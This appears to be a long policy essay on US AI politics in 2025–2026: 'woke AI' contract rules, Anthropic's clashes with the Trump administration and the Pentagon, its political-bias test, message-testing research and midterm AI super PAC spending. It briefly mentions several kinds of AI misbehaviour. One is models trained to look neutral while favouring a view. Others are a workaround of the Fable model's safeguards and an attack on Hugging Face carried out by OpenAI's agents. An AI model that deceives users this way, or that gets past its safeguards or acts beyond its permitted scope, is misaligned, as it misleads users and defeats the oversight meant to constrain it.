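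GSA did keep its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, said she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. She favours testing for bias, but fears that officials will label some content ideological and then refuse to work with the company behind it. The word "unsolicited" offers some protection, because it exempts partisan content that an official asked for.

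### Whether a government should set a model's values by contract

For safety advocates, the order also bears on alignment. If an unintended political slant is a sign that developers have poor control over a model, a large customer that insists on testing for it gives companies a useful reason to learn how to find and change a model's values.

Some of the contract terms would make AI models easier to oversee, whatever one thinks of "woke AI". A model is easier to supervise if its answers indicate when they are uncertain. Energy Department contractors must give advance notice of changes to safety policies that could affect the model's outputs, and must describe their adversarial testing on request. GSA's final clause gives vendors seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. Safety advocates have long wanted companies to share such information with outsiders,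 although the government could demand it without mentioning ideology.

The duty to be neutral is more likely to do harm, because an agency judges a model by its answers. A model can give a tactful answer and still favour one side when it has to choose, as GPT-4o may have done with nationalities. A company that could lose a contract over a paired test has a strong incentive to train the tactful answer and little incentive to check whether the model still favours one side. The methods that concern the Brennan Center have the same flaw. A developer who trains a model to sound neutral while it promotes an official view is training it to mislead users, which alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

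The next president could keep Trump's contract terms but replace his list of dogmas, and companies would then have to adjust their models again. A developer might prepare for this by making a model's political values easy to change. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also help any official who wanted a model to share his opinions.

The order did not include the ban on persuasive AI with "ideological agendas" that the Future of Life Institute wanted, or the weapons safeguards in federal contracts that Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted. The outside critics of GSA's clause whom Will quotes are civil liberties lawyers, a procurement scholar and trade bodies. Safety groups' absence from articles about contract terms doesn't mean that they approved of the order or kept quiet about it.

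Safety groups had a direct interest in the dispute over refusals because a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon is one of the main safeguards against misuse, and GSA's March draft could have jeopardized it. According to MeriTalk, civil liberties advocates warned that the draft could weaken the safeguards in commercial models. AE Studio had urged safety advocates to keep their distance from the left's concerns about bias, but people who work on those concerns were also defending the safeguards.

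## Anthropic and the "woke" label

Careful wording did not keep the "woke" label off Anthropic. The company's comment on the Action Plan asked for testing AI models for weapons risks and tighter control of chips, and did not mention bias. Its head of national security kept to the same themes in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). By then, a White House adviser had already accused Anthropic of promoting "woke AI" in October 2025. In March 2026, after the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on contract terms, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

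### David Sacks's three charges

The quarrel began with an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. He described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. By November he was blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which Roytburg (2025) describes as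 an alleged $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruists.

Sacks combined three charges that need different answers. One, regulatory capture, which Cruz and Vance had also alleged, is about motive. An outsider can partly check it by looking at which companies a law burdens.

The "doomer" charge is about belief, so Anthropic couldn't answer it by keeping quiet about bias. Sacks objected to the company's warnings about dangerous AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped write the Action Plan, made the charge partisan. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports his argument that the safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about its lost influence.

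The charge of political bias concerns what Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tells people. Kahn (2026) reports in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, had long called Claude "woke", and that Sacks adopted the criticism.

Sacks connected the charges with his phrase about a back door, which implied that the state laws Anthropic supported would make chatbots progressive. The law in question, California's SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, which has no obvious connection with a chatbot's politics. Sacks could have argued more convincingly that Anthropic, by opposing the ten-year ban on state AI laws, was defending laws on algorithmic discrimination as well as laws on catastrophic risk.

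But so were Hawley, Blackburn and 17 Republican governors. Leicht argues that Sacks went after safety advocates instead, probably the most pro-technology of his opponents, because there are "no effective altruists in the GOP", so attacking them offends nobody in the party. If Sacks had been as dismissive about jobs or children's mental health, powerful Republicans would have turned on him. Leicht adds that the safety movement had made mistakes, including hasty political alliances. If Leicht is right about the incentives, though, a safety group that corrected those mistakes could still be a convenient target until it had Republican friends who would object.

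### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 21 October without naming Sacks. He began and ended *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) by agreeing with Vance that the country should maximise AI's benefits and minimise its harms.

He first listed Anthropic's work for the government. The company had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, and had Claude running on classified networks. He had also praised the Action Plan and attended an energy summit with Trump. He said Anthropic, like every major AI company, had hired from both parties, and that it had former Trump officials on its advisory council.

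He said the company had "respectfully disagreed" with a single amendment, the ban on state laws, and noted that the Senate had voted against it. He preferred one federal standard but wouldn't wait for Congress. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and he said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

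The exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but a weaker one to the general charge of regulatory capture, since a rule can favour a large company that already complies with it over one that doesn't. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major AI developer to back the bill.

Amodei then argued that American chips in Chinese data centres threatened America's lead far more than a state law did, and he cited two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Hawley, in support. Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. Many people had advised safety advocates to use hawkish arguments like this with Republicans, but such arguments don't help much with officials who have decided to sell the chips, and here the argument opened another dispute. Nolan reports that Amodei had been criticising the administration's handling of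 chip exports, and Leicht says that Sacks's allies in government had resisted stricter controls.

Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude less politically biased than most major rivals. He also cited a Stanford study from May in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased than Claude. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply, because models learn from their training data in ways nobody understands well and developers are "never fully in control of their outputs". A safety advocate would normally cite this lack of control as a reason for alarm, but Amodei used it to argue against judging a model by a few embarrassing answers.

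He barely responded to the "doomer" charge. In defending the company, he mentioned risks in general terms but not pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control, so he presented very little of the case for AI safety.

### The test of political even-handedness

On 13 November the company published its own test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025). Fortune (2025) noted that the test appeared as the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI", four months after order 14319. Anthropic had been reporting simpler, manual versions of the test since February 2025, and says it had been training Claude to avoid partisan stances since early 2024. Its interest in neutrality therefore predated Sacks's posts, though the timing of the larger test may have been deliberate.

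The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of opposing political requests on 150 topics, such as an essay for a Democratic health policy and one for a Republican policy. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded the answers on three things:

- even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers
- opposing perspectives, meaning whether an answer acknowledges the other side
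- refusals

A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The results on this measure are below, with the source of each model's system prompt.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
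| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Meta's |

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, compared with almost none for Grok and 9% for Llama.

The test's obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own model to grade its models. The company checked the grades with OpenAI's GPT-5, whose grades for even-handedness matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. Musk's Grok also finished slightly ahead of Claude, which a company fixing its own results would probably have avoided.

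Still, two graders can agree because they share a slant. Mazeika and colleagues had found that most language models were close together politically, so GPT-5 is a less independent check than a panel of people from both parties would be. The graders also differed over Llama. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one only said that the issue was complex, while Claude marked the pair down for not engaging with the request. Claude's standard seems better, but Llama's poor score partly depends on it.

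Anthropic tested Claude with a system prompt telling it to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 may be due more to the set-up than to the models. A business that builds on Claude can also write different instructions, and the published scores don't measure how Claude would respond under those.

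CAISI's later evaluations measured how often chatbots repeat Chinese Communist Party claims, which does not show whether Claude is fair to American conservatives. In 2026, Trhlik and colleagues found that models' preferences shift with the task. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's results, since Anthropic graded one reply to one short prompt at a time. The two outside studies Amodei had cited predate the Claude models in Anthropic's test. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

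By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a reasonable, if imperfect, case that Claude was no more partisan than its competitors. In early December, Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) presents the visit as an effort to mend relations. Another dispute followed, unrelated to Claude's opinions on health policy.

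### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the military from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. Neither gave way, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two separate laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Contractors also faced restrictions on using Claude in their work for the department.

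Officials described a disagreement over contract terms in the language of the culture war. Kahn quotes Trump calling the company "leftwing nut jobs" who were trying to strong-arm the military. At a hearing in April, Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". Both insults amount to the same accusation as "woke". Sacks had revived his own version of it two days before Hegseth's decision. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reports that he endorsed an old video of the investor Marc Andreessen attacking Biden's AI policy, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. The post had almost 60 million views.

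The limits had no particular connection with the left. Plenty of conservatives dislike mass government surveillance of citizens, and an autonomous weapon that fails endangers its own side. OpenAI accepted a contract that allowed any lawful purpose and highlighted existing restrictions on the same two uses. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that by July OpenAI was saying its Pentagon contracts did not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

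That comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because Anthropic asked for a promise that would still hold if the law changed, while OpenAI's original wording referred to current law and policy. A defence official could object to Anthropic's terms and accept OpenAI's without caring about anyone's politics.

A second confrontation followed in June, after someone found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the commercial version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The government asked the company to withdraw Fable. Amodei judged the risk to be limited and declined, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable Mythos for everyone. More than 100 security experts said in a letter that other models already had the same capabilities. An unnamed official told Politico that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and expect the government not to intervene.

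Anthropic had chosen Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, to review the flaw. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, responded by pointing out that she listed her pronouns online and wore a hat supporting Democrats in her profile picture. Anthropic could not have prevented this response by changing its own wording.

### Two courts disagree about the motive

Anthropic challenged Hegseth's decision under each law separately, and won under one and lost under the other. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled against the Pentagon on the first law, which requires a supply chain risk to come from an "adversary". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. A permanent injunction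 followed.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Neomi Rao joined it and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law covers a risk from "any person", and the majority held that the person need not mean any harm, while Henderson would have required malicious intent. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation.

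The majority saw no connection between the ban and Anthropic's public advocacy. In its view, Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term. The two courts therefore disagreed, on much the same evidence, about whether the administration had punished Anthropic for its views or had only acted over a contract dispute.

The ruling could weaken protections against catastrophic risk, an effect that neither side emphasised. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the way Anthropic trains Claude could count as a risk, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a trained refusal can make a supplier a security risk, companies that want defence work have a reason to train fewer refusals, and they might drop some that guard against catastrophic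 harm.

The Pentagon had meanwhile been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

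*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that advanced models pose to the world. The think tank's argument resembles the unnamed official's remark in June. Anthropic had described AI as a matter of national security to persuade the government to test models, and its opponents were now using that description to justify government power over Anthropic.

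On 18 November the administration also opposed a rehearing. Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant one.

### Whether Anthropic invited the label

Sacks listed several reasons for seeing Anthropic as a partisan opponent, according to CryptoRank. Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 campaign and supported Kamala Harris, and the company had placed articles opposing the administration's policies on state laws and chip exports. It had also hired Biden officials, including Chhabra; Ben Buchanan, who had worked on Biden's chip export rules; and Elizabeth Kelly, the former head of US AISI. The Daily Beast also reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor, was an early funder. Varnham O'Regan reports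 in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the hires aggravated people working on AI in the administration.

A Republican official who knew all this might well have discounted what Anthropic said about China. After the Pentagon dispute, the company hired a lobbying firm with good connections to Trump and recruited more Republicans, which suggests that it accepted part of the criticism.

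But the history doesn't explain the timing of the attacks. Kelly joined in March 2025, and the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic that July. Sacks himself pointed out in October that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. Officials apparently tolerated the hires while they were getting what they wanted. The attacks came when Anthropic backed SB 53, when it refused the Pentagon's terms, and when it declined to withdraw Fable.

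Mark Zuckerberg's case also suggests that an executive can overcome past conflict with Trump. He had suspended Trump from Facebook after the attack on the Capitol, and Trump had threatened him with life in prison. Zuckerberg then donated to the inauguration, put a Trump ally on Meta's board and ended the company's old system of content moderation. Kahn thinks that such gestures have largely kept the big technology companies from becoming targets, although Meta still faced an antitrust case. In a leaked message to staff in March, Amodei similarly said that Anthropic was in trouble because it hadn't donated to Trump or offered him "dictator-style praise", and because it had supported regulation. He later apologised for the message's tone.

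The label mostly followed conflict with the administration, but conflict alone doesn't seem to have been enough. The White House called Doug Fiefia's safety bill in Utah "unfixable" rather than woke, perhaps because calling a Utah Republican woke would have been absurd. Anthropic's record made it possible to use the word against the company. A company with a different record might have avoided the insult, though Fiefia's bill failed even though he avoided it.

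Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Kahn that Anthropic may consider trouble with the administration worth accepting. If it gave in, it might lose employees, who are hard to replace, and customers who had come to Claude because of the Pentagon dispute.

### The September accord

On 29 September, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company in signing a voluntary AI accord with Trump. The companies accepted deadlines at a meeting in December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each was to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

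The White House said these controls would monitor "the alignment of models" and stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, but his administration was now setting deadlines for it and using terms that an alignment researcher might have used.

Anthropic's messaging is unlikely to have caused the change, because it had stayed much the same while officials were insulting the company. The new factor was an attack on Hugging Face in July by OpenAI's agents, which did some of the things safety advocates had warned about. The accord's aim of keeping models out of other people's systems seems to be a response to that attack. Advocates can still claim some indirect credit, because they had already spent years working out the terms and remedies when officials suddenly needed to describe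 the problem.

Other explanations are possible. A voluntary accord was an easy way for the administration to show concern without accepting the binding rules it disliked. In Anthropic's case, new negotiators may also have helped. During the June dispute, Amodei stepped back and let Tom Brown, another co-founder, and Sarah Heck, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, lead the talks. The government lifted the last export restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

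The friendlier tone had limits, whatever its cause. Seven weeks after Anthropic signed the accord, government lawyers were in court defending the company's exclusion from Pentagon work. Two weeks later, White House officials met with the company to discuss how it would keep its models safe.

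## What polls, message tests and campaign advertising show

Safety advocates chose the security framing because they expected weapons and China to worry Republicans more than social harms would. The political cases can't show whether they were right, because a new message usually coincided with a new president, a more powerful model or a contract dispute. Polls and experiments isolate the message's effect better, although they mostly measure the views of voters, not officials. Their results support the framing only modestly. In the most relevant test, messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest age groups, while messages about jobs and children did best overall.

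### Republican voters on AI rules

Republican and Democratic voters seem to have been less divided over AI than politicians were. The Pew Research Center found, in results released in November 2025, that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Two months earlier, Gallup had found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if that slowed AI development.

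A total that high implies a good deal of Republican support. If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45% of adults, more than half of them (25 of those 45 percentage points) must have agreed with the statement, even if everyone else did too.

But the question's wording made it easy to agree. It groups AI safety with data security and defines neither, so someone worried about stolen bank details could say yes without thinking about pathogens. It mentions slower development as a drawback of rules, but not falling behind China, which Republican leaders usually mention. A question that mentioned China might have produced a smaller majority.

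The Seismic Foundation, which produced several other widely quoted figures, campaigns on AI safety, unlike Pew and Gallup. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes it as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. It found that 57% worried about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Yet people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, and ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI. Although Seismic is an AI safety group, that last result fits its advice that campaigners lead with everyday harms.

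### Tests of AI-risk messages

The closest thing to a direct test of the security framing is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study by four researchers, two of them Seismic employees. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans and weighted the answers by age, education, 2024 presidential vote and other factors. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one they saw four random messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

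A simple way to score a message from such answers is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message would have appeared about 3,500 times. A message picked as the best 1,200 times and as the worst 600 times would have scored about +0.17. Every question has one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out at zero. The scores show which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them would change anyone's mind.

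Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. The weapons messages did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

Advocates who talked to Republicans about bioweapons instead of extinction therefore probably chose well. They might have done better still by talking about children or jobs, since Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that such concrete themes beat abstract ones in every demographic group. The three messages about children scored much alike, so the choice among them mattered little. Republican opponents of the ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove, had already been talking about children.

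The researchers tested only part of the security framing. None of their themes was China, cyberattacks or stolen model weights, which AE Studio and Anthropic stressed alongside more familiar dangers. They also tested only three messages per theme, so one odd message, about a therapist chatbot that made its user doubt reality, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, which people do badly.

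Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, came closer to measuring behaviour. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*, it planned experiments in Britain and the United States with eight conditions each. In March 2026 it reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms and then said how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

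The trial and the American test had similar results on extinction but not on jobs, which ranked first in one and in the middle in the other. That difference could come from the countries or from the methods, as only the American researchers made people choose between themes. Neither result shows how reading about a security threat affects Republicans.

A third set of experiments, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, bears on whether advocates needed to separate the two subjects at all. Among 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, they found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Campaigners on each issue have often feared that the other would take attention away from theirs. That fear looks exaggerated, at least as far as the public's attention is concerned. But Republicans have a different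 fear, that people who talk about catastrophe really want to police speech.

### An experiment on disavowal

None of the six American themes was censorship or political bias, so the test can't show whether it helps to tell a conservative that AI safety has nothing to do with either. A suitable experiment would assign Republicans at random to one of five groups:

- a control group, which reads nothing about AI
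- omission: AI could help a terrorist make a pathogen, so the government should test the most powerful models
- disavowal: the same text, plus an assurance that the tests have nothing to do with policing opinions
- adoption: the same text, plus a warning that a chatbot's unplanned political slant shows how little control its makers have
- combination: the same text, plus a passage on discrimination in hiring and lending, much as Biden's order put the two together

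Everyone would then say whether they supported a specific bill requiring such tests, and could send their senator a message about it. They would also say whether they expected the tests to lead to censorship. If disavowal raised support without reducing that expectation, it would be working for a different reason from the one its users give.

Assuring voters that pathogen tests have nothing to do with speech might also do harm. Those who had never connected the two could start to wonder why anyone felt the need to deny a link. The conservative sceptic who told AE Studio that "alignment" sounded left-wing would probably welcome the assurance, but he already knew about the dispute.

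The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size d between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the share who support the bill. If p is about half and the difference is five percentage points, that comes to roughly 1,570 per group, or 7,850 Republicans in all. With 500 Republicans split five ways, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points, far more than one sentence of reassurance is likely to produce. They should also recruit Democrats, in case the sentence that wins over a Republican puts them off.

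### Why legislators may respond differently

Even a clear result among voters might not hold in Congress. A staffer has often heard the argument before and can question the person making it, and the member she works for depends on party leaders and donors as well as voters. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on nearly 1,800 policy questions with what the American government then did. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of economic elites and organised interests. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public matters more when an issue is prominent, which AI was not when they wrote.

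Policymakers and the public may prefer different messages. ControlAI, a British campaign group, persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophic risks, which do badly in message tests. Signing a statement isn't the same as passing a law, and British politicians are a poor guide to how Republicans would respond. Still, ControlAI's success fits AE Studio's account of its own briefings, in which congressional staff became more alarmed as they learned more. A long conversation with an expert can make a strange danger more believable than the single sentence shown in a message test can.

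Officials were also more divided than voters. Merve Hickok, whose non-profit works on fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money from the opposing camps had polarised the field, so policymakers either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resisted it. If she is right, an experiment on Republican voters could easily miss the suspicion that advocates met in Washington.

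Advocates could test their briefings on state legislators, who number more than 7,000. They would randomly send each office one of two versions, differing only in whether they disavowed rules on speech, and count how many offices from each group asked for a meeting. Congress has too few Republicans for this comparison, and many of the disputed AI laws came from the states.

### Public First and its rivals

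Political consultants had to decide how to spend tens of millions of dollars on AI messaging in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* describes the August 2025 launch of Leading the Future, the first large network of AI super PACs. Its founders copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily to defeat the industry's critics.

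Brad Carson, the Democrat who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, set up Public First to oppose it. Two more industry committees joined in, according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*. The spending figures below for the first two networks come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

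| Network | Main backers | Candidates it wanted | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and undisclosed donors | Supporters of stricter AI rules | Over $63 million spent, by its own count |
| Leading the Future | Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife; the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Supporters of light federal rules in place of state ones | At least $54 million spent |
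| American Technology Excellence Project | Meta | State politicians who oppose AI regulation | $65 million planned |
| Innovation Council Action | David Sacks | Politicians committed to Trump's AI framework | At least $100 million planned |

Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of Carson and Stewart's network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the group from spending Anthropic's money on elections. That money can still help candidates indirectly, because if it pays for the group's staff and issue campaigns, the group can spend other people's donations on candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the network's electoral side.

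The network had one committee for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values.

On 17 July 2026, Public First Action announced its largest effort aimed at the right, a separate $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia (2026), *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project began with more than $7 million of advertising about four Republicans who had backed such safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. They were Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, and Byron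 Donalds, a congressman running for governor of Florida.

These politicians came to the subject in different ways. Cotton is a hawk on China, and Amodei had cited him on chip exports. Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta after reports that it let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. He wasn't up for election in 2026, so the advertising about him had some purpose other than winning a seat. A Republican politician who sees a safety group praise Hawley on television learns that supporting AI rules brings some protection, whatever the advertisement says about pathogens.

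### Advertisements that did not mention AI

Most of the networks' candidate advertisements that journalists have quoted are about subjects other than AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks often left AI out. Leading the Future funded advertisements that promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, Public First's committees also changed their stance on Trump to suit the voters when advertising for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

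Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, had introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. The legislation fit the security framing closely and would have been easy to advertise. The advertisement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) instead had Trump saying that she "will never let you down". An advertisement for an Oregon Democrat praised her for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

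The industry side did sometimes bring up China. An early advertisement for Gober mentioned investment in American technology and the race to beat China but, as Gold observed, never named AI.

Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since its position was unpopular. Public First's silence is more informative, because Gallup's figures suggest that most voters shared its position. Its strategists apparently thought that few people would choose a candidate based on AI rules, at least in the primaries, where the networks spent most of their money. But they were trying to elect Maloy, not to persuade Utah Republicans that models need testing, so their choice is good evidence about what wins a Republican primary but not about how to argue for AI safety.

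### The November results

By Sledge's count, the networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single Democratic congressional primary in New York. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, who had written the state's law on advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him. He lost, so outspending the other network evidently wasn't enough to decide the race.

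Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won in November, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First's winners included Democrats Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. Several Republicans it supported lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

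Neither total measures persuasion. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. A committee that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and eight who each have a 50% chance, can expect 42 winners even if its advertisements have no effect. A group that picks harder races can have a worse record even if its advertising is better.

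Public First featured Donalds in its July campaign, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him. He became governor-elect, so both networks can count him as a success, although he ended up favouring state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed.

The year also favoured Democrats everywhere. They won in places as Republican as South Carolina, where industry committees had spent $4.8 million on the losing senator, Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely stopped directly supporting candidates by the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. So although Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation, his advertisements had done little to cause the change in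 political mood behind them.

Voters had turned against AI, or at least against data centres. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. A vote against a data centre is at least as likely to reflect concern about electricity bills or noise as fear of superintelligence.

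Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated at all in the places where her party needed it to. She was one lobbyist speaking after a defeat, and she was referring to Trump's use of the phrase to justify building faster. Republicans unmoved by that argument might still want the government to stop Chinese spies from stealing an AI model. A committee could test this by randomly assigning counties to see an advertisement about either stolen models or children, then polling Republicans in both groups.
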